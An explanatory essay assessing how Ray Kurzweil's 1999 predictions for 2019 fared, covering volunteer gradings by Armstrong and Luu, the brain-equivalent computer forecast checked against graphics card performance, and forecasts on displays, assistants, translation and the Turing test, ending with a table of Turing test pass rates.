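# Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 and how they were graded

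## The forecasts and the 2020 grading

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who built a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, a line of music synthesizers, and commercial speech recognition software. Since 1990 he has also written books about the future of computing. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he argued that computers would overtake human intelligence within a few decades, and he gave one chapter each to 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He predicted that by 2009 telephones would translate between languages and most routine business would go through a simulated person. By 2019, a cheap computer would match the human brain in raw calculation, people would look at virtual worlds through their glasses, and some would have taken automated personalities as companions or lovers. By 2029, machines would claim to be conscious and people would largely believe them. By 2099, no clear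 line would separate humans from computers.

Kurzweil got this timetable from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that measures of information technology improve exponentially because each advance helps produce the next. Engineers, for example, use existing chips to design faster ones. Something that improves exponentially doubles at regular intervals, but Kurzweil also held that the interval was shrinking. By his reckoning, computers doubled in speed every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and every twelve months by the time he wrote. Twenty yearly doublings multiply speed about a million times, which is roughly how he arrived at computing capacity equal to a brain's by 2019. Most of the 2019 chapter, however, rests on his own judgement about questions the law does not cover, such as whether schools would hand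 teaching over to software or whether anyone would want to wear a display all day.

All four chapters are in the present tense, as if written by somebody living in that year. This makes them lively but hard to score, because the grammar doesn't show which sentences Kurzweil meant as forecasts. "Keyboards are rare, although they still exist" is plainly a forecast. "It is now fully recognized that the brain comprises many specialized regions" was known to anatomists long before 1999, and seems to be there mainly to introduce the next sentence, about algorithms copied from the brain.

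The dialogues that follow the chapters make it even harder to tell what Kurzweil predicted. In them, the author talks to Molly, a fictional woman who lives in the year just described. In the 2009 dialogue, Molly reports that new drugs have eliminated most cancers as a major killer, and the author answers that he had not been willing to predict that. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a 2010 IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie, called this having it both ways. Molly also says that she doesn't see the popular virtual partners he forecast, and he suggests that it might just be her social circle. These exchanges are jokes, but in the same conversation Kurzweil calls his predictions "fairly conservative" and says that they rest on trends he "could touch and feel", so it is fair to hold him to the chapters.

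### Armstrong's grading

In April 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out to check the 2019 chapter. He split it into 105 statements, many of them a single sentence, including everything phrased as a claim about the future, however implausible or trivial. Where a statement made little sense alone, he added context in square brackets and told graders to ignore the brackets. He asked for volunteers on LessWrong, an online forum whose members take a strong interest in AI and forecasting.

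Each volunteer, or assessor, received a file with the statements in random order and graded at least ten, starting from the top. Because some assessors would stop early, keeping the chapter's order would have given the statements about computers more grades than those about philosophy. Assessors used a five-point scale on which 1 meant true, 2 weakly true, 3 cannot decide, 4 weakly false and 5 false, so lower scores meant more accurate predictions. They were to judge only accuracy, regardless of how obvious or specific a statement was, and to interpret ambiguous words intuitively.

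The graders were also told to judge the world as it stood in 2019. This instruction mattered in April 2020 because the pandemic had just closed schools and offices. Kurzweil had forecast that human teachers would often be far from their students and that most meetings would not require people to be in the same place. Both forecasts suddenly looked right, for reasons that had little to do with technological progress.

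Armstrong got 46 volunteers with working email addresses, and 34 sent back grades. Of these, 24 worked through the whole list. The 34 assessors gave 3,078 grades, about 91 each. Five grades were question marks, which Armstrong counted as "cannot decide". Four assessors left gaps instead of working straight down the list, but excluding them did not change the results to two significant figures.

Most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were graded false or weakly false. Armstrong put the "false" grades at more than half. One reader read the shares off Armstrong's chart as about 50% false, 15% weakly false, 10% undecided, 12% weakly true and 12% true. That reader, who knew the results of an earlier grading, had guessed that 35 to 45% of the grades would be "false".

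To measure how far the assessors agreed, Armstrong calculated the standard deviation of the grades for each statement. It is 0 when everyone gives the same grade, 1.4 when the grades are spread evenly over all five options, and 2 when half the assessors answer "true" and half "false". The average across the 105 statements was 0.97, which Armstrong described as a medium tendency to agree.

That average can hide very different patterns of grades. If half the assessors call a statement weakly true and half call it weakly false, the standard deviation is 1 and there is no verdict. The standard deviation is almost the same, 0.94, if 32 of 34 call it false and two call it true, although the verdict is then very clear. Two people who misread the scale, taking 5 to mean "most true", could produce the second pattern, and a reader had warned Armstrong beforehand that somebody would do this. The results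 make such a misreading unlikely, because five statements, all about lifelike virtual contact, got a 5 from every assessor who graded them. Anyone who had reversed the scale would have given them a 1.

The two statements with the best average scores have little to do with faster computers. "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue" scored 1.3. A statement that people try to protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption, while a database somewhere stores practically their every move, scored 1.4. Armstrong defended the first by pointing out that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, and he thought the privacy forecast was non-trivial. The second defence is better, because predicting that poverty will still exist in twenty years doesn't require the law of accelerating returns or any other theory of technology.

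The assessors disagreed most about the claim that computing is everywhere and so "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue", which had a standard deviation of 1.7. The claim that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories, which in practice means hard disks, was second at 1.6. Both figures are above 1.4, so opinions had clustered at the two ends of the rating scale. Armstrong considered the hard-disk claim false and suspected that the word "fully" had caused the disagreement.

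The programmer Dan Luu, who published a long review of futurists' records in 2022, objected to adding up the grades. Assessors could skip statements, so in Luu's view one can learn almost nothing from the pooled shares about how many forecasts came true. That is a real flaw in principle, but it does little harm here because 24 people graded every statement, and each statement has between 24 and 34 grades. Luu preferred to average the grades for each statement and round to the nearest whole number, which makes only 3 of the 105 statements "true". The same method makes only 32 statements (30%) "false" and leaves the other 70 in between. A few dissenters are enough to pull an average away from 1 or 5, so the 3 is better read as the number of statements that almost nobody disputed.

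### Earlier and stricter gradings

Armstrong had published an earlier assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), which graded 172 statements from the book's chapter on 2009. Nine of the eighteen volunteers submitted grades, 531 in total. They found 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. The 42% was far below the score Kurzweil had given himself.

The 2013 assessment used different rules from the 2020 one, and they are listed in a companion post on method, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*. Assessors could count a forecast as true if it had come true by 2011, because Armstrong suspected that Kurzweil had squeezed many of them into a "ten years from now" format. They were told to assume a statement was about the United States unless it named another place, to ask whether someone who believed the forecast in 1999 could have profited from it, and to give Kurzweil no benefit of the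 doubt where he was ambiguous. The 2020 instructions dropped the grace period, named no country and let assessors handle ambiguity by intuition. Because the 2013 rules were more lenient about dates but stricter about wording, the fall from 42% to 24% is an imprecise measure of how much worse the twenty-year forecasts were.

A second group graded the 2009 statements in parallel on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earn points. They had nearly the same instructions but chose which statements to work on. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that they rated only 30% of the statements true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. The change in volunteers and method lowered the score by 12 points, compared with a drop of 18 points between the two chapters. The 2019 forecasts still look worse than the 2009 ones when compared with the harsher group's grades, but the gap is smaller than in the headline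 figures.

Luu's own grading gave Kurzweil 7%, with four of 59 items right. It used a different list, the bulleted forecasts on Wikipedia's page about Kurzweil as the page stood when his business partner Peter Diamandis cited it to support a claim that Kurzweil was 86% accurate. These forecasts come from several books and carry dates from 1985 to 2019. Luu threw out items too ill-defined to judge and marked the rest right or wrong, so near misses counted as wrong. Every part of a forecast had to be right. Kurzweil had said that people in 2009 would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized computers were right. Luu's examples of correct forecasts included safe ones, such as the wide use of cochlear implants and the absence of a global economic collapse.

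| Grading | What it covered | Who graded | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's panel, 2013 | 172 statements about 2009 | 9 volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia, 2013 | 171 of the same statements | Volunteers on a points site | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's panel, 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 items dated 1985 to 2019 | Luu alone | 7% | 93% |

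("Right" and "wrong" include the weak grades in the first three rows. The remainder is undecided.)

Luu graded a different list of predictions, but a smaller exercise suggests that marking rules can account for most of a gap like the one between 42% and 7%. Before recruiting anyone for the first grading, Armstrong picked ten paragraphs at random from the 2009 chapter and graded them himself. He found five true to some extent, four false and one impossible to classify. A reader then graded the same ten and gave Kurzweil 10 to 20%. The two largely agreed on the facts, but Armstrong called a paragraph weakly true if most of it held up, while the reader wanted every part to be basically right. The reader added that Kurzweil would have scored higher if graded sentence by sentence.

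### Weak points of the method

Scoring sentence by sentence, as Armstrong's panels did, can count one error several times, because sentences in a chapter depend on each other. Judging by the numbering, Armstrong split one paragraph about three-dimensional telephone calls into six statements, and another about an artificial environment for the sense of touch into five. If nobody owns the touch environment, its resolution cannot match human skin and people cannot prefer it to ordinary contact. All five unanimous failures come from these two paragraphs. The effect on the total is modest, since even if the assessors had called all eleven statements false, counting each paragraph once would only lower the share of false statements from about 50% to about 45%. Statements on different topics are linked too. Kurzweil's "direct-eye display", meaning glasses or contact lenses that project images onto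 the retina, appears under computers, education, disabilities and communication, so one device that people had not taken up by 2019 lowers his score in all four.

Splitting a prediction into parts can also earn it undeserved credit. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the nine assessors marked the first half false and the second half true, and in a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* wondered why a mere qualification should count as a success. Rennie wrote in IEEE Spectrum that throughout the 2009 chapter Kurzweil joins clearly correct statements to others that are somewhat off. Such a sentence scores 50% if it is split in two, but if it is graded whole it fails, or gets a "weakly true" from a generous reader.

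Some of the statements were already true when Kurzweil made them. The one about specialised brain regions drew more "cannot decide" grades than any other in 2020, apparently because assessors did not know how to grade a fact phrased as a forecast. One reader pointed out that the Greek physician Herophilus had already distinguished the cerebrum from the cerebellum. Armstrong's rule was to include whatever Kurzweil had phrased as a forecast. This kept the organiser from influencing the score by removing easy forecasts, which is a real risk because almost any correct forecast looks obvious in hindsight. But it also means that the share of true statements is little evidence of foresight, because a book with many more statements like the one about the brain would have scored better.

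Much of the 2019 chapter also depends on the words "routinely", "widely", "ubiquitous" and "rarely", to which Kurzweil attached no numbers. *Assessing Kurzweil* instructed its assessors in 2013 to interpret unclear terms as a reader in 1999 would have, and described this as perhaps the most important part of their job. The assessors in 2020 had only their intuition. The lack of a specified country may well explain the disagreement over students without computers, since an assessor who pictured American undergraduates and one who pictured the world's schoolchildren could give opposite grades and both be right.

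The graders were self-selected, both as LessWrong readers and as volunteers for several hours of unpaid work. It isn't obvious which way this biased the result. People on that forum tend to take rapid progress in AI seriously, which might have made them lenient toward Kurzweil, but they also enjoy catching out an overconfident forecaster. Luu doubted that votes from an online forum deserve much trust. That seems too harsh for statements about keyboards and household robots, which anyone can check by looking around. The doubt is more reasonable for statements about microscopic machines or quantum-based lenses, because a volunteer may not know the state of the art and nobody checked the answers.

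Forecast grades can be checked. Holden Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) describes a project in which the research firm Arb graded hundreds of old forecasts and offered readers five dollars for each entry it changed because of their criticism. In 2012, one of Armstrong's readers had proposed a neater test, in which half the assessors would get each forecast and the other half its opposite, to see whether the two rates of agreement added up to more than 100%. Neither of Armstrong's panels had such a control.

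The largest gap in the 2020 grading is that it included no other forecasters to compare Kurzweil with. Armstrong ended his results by saying he strongly suspected that most people's 1999 predictions about 2019 would have been a lot worse. He may be right, but his data cannot show it, and the available figures for other forecasters don't clearly support him. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, examined a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. A panel of eight experts judged about 45% of them accurate. Arb's project covered predictions in the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, most of them looking at least thirty years ahead. According to Karnofsky, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right and Robert Heinlein closer to 35%.

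All of them beat Kurzweil's 24% over a longer period, but the scores are hard to compare because some forecasts were easier than others. One of the best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list was, in full, "Pervasive business use of computers", and Heinlein got credit for saying that there would be no time travel. Kurzweil's predictions included details about booths, lenses, resolutions and habits, any of which could be wrong. Arb tried to account for this by also rating each forecast's difficulty, from common knowledge at the time to things that no existing trend suggested. Armstrong's panels did not rate difficulty, and even with such ratings Karnofsky found no clear benchmark for a good score. He judged Kurzweil to be somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

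Muehlhauser noted that, for Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, there is no poll from the time asking informed people how likely they thought each one was. A little evidence of this sort may survive for Kurzweil. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading the book in high school when it came out and marking in the margins which forecasts seemed believable. With enough copies like that, someone could compare Kurzweil's forecasts with his readers' judgments.

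## A $1,000 computer equal to a human brain

Kurzweil's forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain by 2019 is the most exact one in the chapter. He estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion (2×10¹⁶) calculations per second. He considered this estimate conservatively high and noted that other estimates were ten to a thousand times lower.

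Kurzweil based his projection for the machine on specialised chips that run neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through a web of weighted connections loosely modelled on the brain's. In 1997, $2,000 worth of these chips performed about 2 billion connection calculations per second. He assumed that this speed would double every twelve months, because engineers would double both the number of components on a chip and the speed of each component every two years. After 23 doublings, $2,000 worth of chips would perform about 1.7×10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020. An ordinary personal computer would reach that level in 2025, but he preferred the earlier date because he expected most computing to use neural networks by then.

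The book gives two prices for 2019, both in 1999 dollars. The chapter says that a $4,000 device would roughly equal the brain, while the timeline at the back says $1,000. The chapter's endnote supports the $4,000 figure, since 22 doublings give 16 million billion calculations per second for that price. On the same curve, $1,000 would buy a quarter of that in 2019 and the full amount only in 2021. Kurzweil allowed that he "may be off by a year or two", but the choice of price makes a fourfold difference when comparing the forecast with real machines.

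### The curve behind the doubling

To support the trend, Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from 1900 to 1998 by the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. The first is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed in the 1830s and never finished. Kurzweil dated it to 1900, when he thought its technology became feasible. The last is a Pentium II PC. He fitted a fourth-order polynomial, a curve that can bend several times. On a logarithmic scale it was nearly straight, with a slight upward bend that he took as evidence that the doublings were speeding up.

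The data in his endnotes only partly support a doubling every twelve months. Price-performance doubled about once a year between the Pentium PC of 1993 and the Pentium II of 1998. But from the IBM PC of 1982 to the Pentium II, it doubled ten times in sixteen years, or once every 19 months. At that pace, starting from the same neural chips, $1,000 would buy 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2036.

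Luu objects to the fitted curve, saying Kurzweil combined points from silicon chips with a single much older one and fitted what looks like a cubic, which the old point forces to rise steeply in the future. That doesn't match the 1999 chart, where 31 of the 49 machines predate integrated circuits. The brain forecast also doesn't depend on the upward bend, since Kurzweil used a constant yearly doubling as the more conservative choice.

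Luu's other, stronger objection is that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored what was producing it. Luu recalls that chip makers were then racing to beat an industry roadmap and briefly succeeded, so growth looked faster than exponential. Engineers already expected this pace to end. They also expected the end of Dennard scaling, which let smaller transistors run faster without making the chip hotter, and undergraduate courses taught that it would end.

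The engineers were right, and clock speed, one of Kurzweil's two sources of growth, largely stopped increasing. The fastest Pentium II of 1998 ran at 450 megahertz. If speeds had kept doubling every two years, a chip in 2019 would have run at about 650 gigahertz. The GeForce RTX 2080 Super, a graphics card for video games that Nvidia released in July 2019, runs at about 1.8 gigahertz.

### What $1,000 bought

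Graphics cards are a fair test of the forecast because, like Kurzweil's neural chips, they do many simple calculations at once. The RTX 2080 Super cost $699. US consumer prices rose by about 53% between 1999 and 2019, so $1,000 in 1999 was worth about $1,535 in 2019 dollars. That was enough for 2.2 of these cards, with nothing left for the rest of the computer.

A card's speed depends on how precise its numbers are. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which have about seven decimal places, to keep comparisons consistent, but notes that newer chips often run faster in less precise formats. Neural networks usually work well with 16 bits or fewer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that specialised features such as these raised price-performance by up to ten times, on top of the ordinary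 trend. The 16-bit row below is therefore a reasonable middle estimate. The second card is Nvidia's RTX 5080, which came out in January 2025 at $999 and was still on sale in 2026.

| Precision | 2019 card: operations per second | Shortfall | 2025 card: operations per second | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2.4×10¹³ | 820 times | 1.1×10¹⁴ | 190 times |
| 16-bit | 2.0×10¹⁴ | 100 times | 4.3×10¹⁴ | 47 times |
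| 8-bit | 3.9×10¹⁴ | 51 times | 8.6×10¹⁴ | 23 times |
| 4-bit | 7.8×10¹⁴ | 26 times | 1.7×10¹⁵ | 12 times |

(Each figure is what $1,000 in 1999 money buys at launch prices, using Nvidia's peak speeds. The shortfall is relative to 2×10¹⁶.)

For the $4,000 version, the shortfalls are a quarter as large. The 2019 card would still have to be about 25 times as fast at 16 bits and 6 times as fast at 4 bits, so the forecast was wrong at either price and at every precision. The table also overstates the cards' performance, because Nvidia counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while one of Kurzweil's connection calculations includes both. Real programs also rarely keep a card at its peak speed. Luu marked this forecast "undefined" rather than grading it, on the grounds that raw operations per second are close to meaningless as a measure of a computer. They are a poor guide to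 how fast a particular program will run, but the 2019 card falls short of the forecast even on the most generous count.

Kurzweil's growth rate was not far off, however. The computing power that $1,000 could buy rose from a billion calculations per second in 1997 to 2×10¹⁴ in 2019, doubling about every 15 months, compared with every 12 on his curve. Over 22 years, that difference left the 2019 card about twenty times below his curve. Some of the growth came from switching to less precise numbers, which chip makers can't keep doing indefinitely.

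Estimates put the recent pace lower. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* cites a finding that the price-performance of graphics chips used in machine learning doubled about every two years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* says that costs fall by 30% a year, nearly the same rate. The research group Epoch AI found a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. Price-performance rose even more slowly between the two cards in the table, increasing 2.2-fold at 16 bits in five and a half years. Yearly doubling would have multiplied it by 45.

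Kurzweil assumed that the cost of a chip would stay fairly constant, but the best ones have become much more expensive. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), launch prices of Nvidia's top data-centre chips rose by 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, or about fortyfold. The computing power that a fixed budget buys has therefore grown much more slowly than the speed of the newest chips.

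If price-performance doubles every two years, the 2025 card's 47-fold gap at 16 bits will close in about 2036. A figure from Kurzweil leads to almost the same date. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he put the latest hardware at 135 billion calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar, or 1.35×10¹⁴ for $1,000. That is about 150 times short of his prediction, or about 80 times after allowing for inflation since 1999. At two years per doubling, the 80-fold gap closes in 2036 or 2037. His figure is rough, since he also said that progress since 1939 had been 75-quadrillionfold, while the start and end values he gave work out to 19-quadrillionfold.

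Memory is further behind. Kurzweil put the brain's capacity at about a million billion bits and expected that much computer memory to cost $1,000 by 2023. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, so $1,000 in 1999 money buys about one four-thousandth of the target. Ordinary computer memory is cheaper than graphics card memory, but not nearly cheap enough to close the gap.

### How much computing a brain needs

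Kurzweil's estimate of 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain is far less certain than the price of a graphics card. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible, based on how neurons work. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He and Kurzweil differ most on how often neurons fire. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at every connection, while Carlsmith assumed the average neuron fires about once a second or less. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 operations for each signal that crosses a connection, which accounts for much of the width of his range.

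Kurzweil has changed his numbers too. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), his 2005 book put all living human brains together at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. That is about 10¹⁶ per brain for a population of ten billion, which he had assumed in 1999, and half his earlier estimate.

The 2005 book's price forecasts were also much more cautious. It predicted that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The 1999 book had forecast a thousand brains' worth, or 2×10¹⁹, by 2029, and even its slower curve for ordinary personal computers would have passed 6×10¹⁷ by 2030.

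In the 2024 interview, Kurzweil said he had figured that "about a trillion" calculations per second would achieve what people can do, and that this would happen in 2029. Taken literally, the figure is 1/20,000 of his 1999 estimate and makes little sense as a forecast, because at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, a trillion already cost less than $8, and the 1999 book had expected a $1,000 computer to reach a trillion by 2009. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, the unit he was using for his chart. That is about three doublings above 135 billion, which fits 2029 quite well, and it would give 10¹⁵ calculations per second for $1,000.

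| Calculations per second for one brain | Where the figure comes from | When $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Kurzweil in 2024, taken literally | Before 2019 |
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's range | Before 2019 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 2027 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil in 2005 | 2034 |
| 2×10¹⁶ | Kurzweil in 1999 | 2036 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of Carlsmith's range | 2041 |

(In 1999 dollars, at 16 bits, assuming that price-performance doubles every two years from the 2025 card.)

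The forecast was therefore true in 2019 if a brain needs no more than about 2×10¹⁴ calculations per second, which is well within Carlsmith's range. But the 2019 chapter gives 20 million billion (2×10¹⁶) in the same sentence as the forecast, so a grader should use that figure. For someone who wants to know when brain-scale hardware becomes cheap, the choice of estimate for the brain matters more than any detail of the price curve.

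### Hardware and ability

Kurzweil thought intelligence required more than fast hardware. The 1999 book lists the right formulas and knowledge as separate requirements, and the 2005 book, as quoted by AI Impacts, calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient". In 1999 he expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029, a decade after they matched the brain in speed. In that test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

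Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's speed, around 2010. IBM's Sequoia reached that peak speed in 2012, about two years late. Despite its speed, it could not do most of what a person can, and the US government used it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

Kurzweil argued from brain research that the software would arrive in time. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument from his 2005 book, the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data from them were doubling every year, and working models of the brain followed soon after. AI Impacts objects that although this shows software improving quickly in some sense, Kurzweil never compares the improvement with hardware progress or measures it in years. His date for the Turing test was therefore based much less on calculation than his date for the hardware.

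Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 most computing would go to neural networks and genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions to a problem. Luu graded a weaker paraphrase, that both were "in wide use", and marked it wrong because it required both. Kurzweil's original claim was almost certainly false in 2019 as well. Neural networks alone may since have come to account for most computing, at least in raw operations, though nobody keeps a full count. Kurzweil was right about the shift toward neural networks. The RTX 2080 Super has circuits dedicated to the multiplications and additions they need, and its 16-bit speed in the table comes from those circuits.

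The forecast about materials was wrong. Kurzweil expected silicon transistors to stop shrinking by 2020 and three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that can act as transistors, to be "a prevalent form of computing circuitry" by 2019. In August 2019, Max Shulaker's group at MIT presented a nanotube processor with about 14,000 transistors, while the RTX 2080 Super has 13.6 billion silicon ones. Manufacturers did start stacking circuitry in layers, most notably in flash memory, but they made the layers from silicon.

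## Displays, assistants, schools, roads and medicine

Kurzweil also predicted what people would wear, whom they would talk to, how they would learn and how long they would live. These depend on habits, laws and biology as much as on chips, so more computing power would not have made most of the chapter's other forecasts correct. The verdicts below cover thirteen of these forecasts and are independent of the grades from Armstrong's panel.

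| Forecast for 2019 | In 2019 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-eye displays in routine use | False | False |
| Keyboards rare | False | False |
| Touch simulation "fully convincing" | False | False |
| Computers addressed like a human assistant | False | Largely true |
| Good speech-to-speech translation routinely available | Partly true | True |
| Relationships with automated personalities beginning | True | True |
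| Reports of machines passing the Turing test, but no valid pass | Largely true | True |
| Simulated teachers do most teaching | False | False |
| Most meetings don't require physical proximity | Possible, but not usual | Possible and common |
| Automated driving on nearly all roads | False | False |
| Household robots ubiquitous | False | False |
| Life expectancy above one hundred | False | False |
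| Wearable health monitors widely used for diagnosis | Partly true | Largely true |

### Displays, keyboards and touch

Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would routinely see three-dimensional images through their glasses or contact lenses. These direct-eye displays would have a higher resolution than the eye can see. An image could move with the wearer's head, like a document held in front of the face. It could also stay fixed in the room, so that a distant caller seemed to be sitting in a chair, or it could block out the room altogether.

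The idea was plausible. The book's timeline mentions a retinal display that a company called Microvision had built by 1998, with consumer versions due in 1999. But by 2019 no such product was popular. Google had stopped selling its Glass headset to consumers in 2015. Manufacturers shipped roughly six million virtual- and augmented-reality headsets in 2019, compared with about 1.4 billion smartphones.

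Phones are probably much of the reason display glasses haven't become common. Kurzweil correctly predicted thin, sharp hand-held displays weighing only ounces, but he thought people would usually prefer text projected in front of their eyes. A phone does most of what he wanted from the glasses, and its owner can put it away. A headset has to be light, bright and cool enough to wear all day, and it stays on the wearer's face during conversations. Apple's Vision Pro can overlay images on a room or block the room out, but it costs $3,499 and its separate battery lasts about two hours. *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong*, a critic's 2023 essay written before the headset went on sale, says its projected sales had already dropped from 1 million to 150,000.

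Smart glasses are selling much better in 2026, but nearly all of them lack a display. EconoTimes' *AI Glasses Put Captions in View as Global Shipments Reach 4.2 Million* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped in the first half of the year, 3.4 million of them from Meta. Tang (2026), in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, used a broader category from another firm, Counterpoint, and found that 96% of the glasses had no display. If the same share applies to Omdia's count, only about 170,000 pairs had one. Shipments of augmented-reality glasses grew by 449% in a year, but from a low base (Horne, *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, 2026).

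The popular smart glasses have cameras, microphones and speakers. They are closer to the 2019 chapter's "auditory lenses", which would play sounds from glasses or jewellery. Even these have a small market. TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) cites shipments of 3.5 million units of smart eyewear in the second quarter, or about 14 million a year at that rate, compared with the more than a billion smartphones people buy each year.

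Kurzweil's prediction that "keyboards are rare" was wrong in 2019 and still is. He expected speech and gestures to replace typing. Speech recognition did become good, and swiping is arguably a gesture, but phone makers also put a keyboard on the screen. Dictation is awkward on a train or in a shared office, and typing lets people revise a sentence privately. His forecast that "the vast majority of transactions include a simulated person" failed for a similar reason. Buying something online takes a few taps, and few customers want to discuss the purchase with a simulated person.

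Touch did worst of all, along with lifelike virtual presence. These are the five statements that every assessor called false:

- Phone calls routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images, seen through direct-eye displays.
- A person can be fooled about whether somebody else is physically present.
- An "all-enveloping tactile environment" is widely available and fully convincing.
- The technology is popular for medical examinations and for sex with human or simulated partners.
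- People often prefer it to ordinary contact, even when a human partner is nearby.

Kurzweil knew that touch would be harder to simulate than sight or sound. He thought it would need a special booth, while the other two would need only lenses, but he still underestimated the problem. The booth would have to reproduce pressure, temperature, texture and moisture all over the skin, and push back safely when somebody leaned on a virtual table. Chips have improved exponentially, but the motors, pumps and heaters it would need have not. In 2019 consumers could buy game controllers that vibrate, and a few companies sold gloves that press on the fingertips. Nothing on general sale in 2026 comes close to the booth he described.

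### Assistants, translation and companions

Kurzweil did better on language software. He predicted that people would talk to computers as they would to a human assistant and choose the computer's personality, perhaps copying a friend's. The forecast was false in 2019, when Siri and Alexa could set timers and play music but could rarely follow a conversation. Large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of writing, made it largely true within a few years. More than a billion people now use assistants built on these models, though many still type their requests.

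Kurzweil predicted that "high-quality speech-to-speech language translation" would be routinely available for most common language pairs. By 2019 anyone with a smartphone could get a spoken translation for free. It worked for asking directions but was unreliable in ordinary conversation, so he was right only about availability. Translation has since reached the quality he predicted. He had already forecast that translating telephones would be in common use by 2009, so he was repeating a prediction with a later date.

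A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil overestimated change in hardware and biology but was generally much better on software. The commenter added that nobody could have predicted computers' recent progress in conversation just by extrapolating from the translation and speech recognition methods of 1999. That is to Kurzweil's credit, but it also means his best forecasts relied little on the kind of curve he used for hardware.

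Kurzweil predicted that people would be "beginning to have relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers, and lovers", though the personalities would still lack human subtlety. Such relationships did exist by 2019, but *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* marks the prediction as wrong because it says there were none. The companion app Replika had launched in 2017, and the developers of Microsoft's Chinese chatbot Xiaoice reported that it had talked with more than 660 million people since 2014. Few of those users would have called it a relationship, but Kurzweil had predicted only that such relationships would be beginning. In a 2025 survey by the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% of US teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, and about half used one regularly.

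### The Turing test

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 there would be "prevalent reports" of computers passing the Turing test, but that these tests would not meet the standards of knowledgeable observers, and that the consensus would be that no computer had yet passed a valid test. Some accounts reverse this prediction. AGIRecord, a website that lists failed predictions about AI, attributes to him the claim that computers in 2019 would "routinely pass the Turing Test", and marks him wrong because none did. That claim resembles his forecast for 2029, as does another prediction the page counts as failed, that machines would claim to be conscious.

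Kurzweil's forecast that reports of computers passing the Turing test would be "prevalent" was largely right in 2019. The best-known report dated from 2014, when a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations. Newspapers announced that it had passed, but most AI researchers disagreed. "Prevalent" was an exaggeration, since there were few such reports.

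The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen produced much stronger evidence in 2025. In their experiment, a judge chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to pick the human. A judge guessing at random would pick the machine half the time. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from a paid survey site (Dolan 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). Some models were told only that they were in a Turing test, while others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Jones and Bergen later recruited 205 more people for a replication with longer chats.

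| System | Persona, 5 minutes | No persona, 5 minutes | Persona, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% | Not tested |

(Share of games in which the judge took the machine for the human.)

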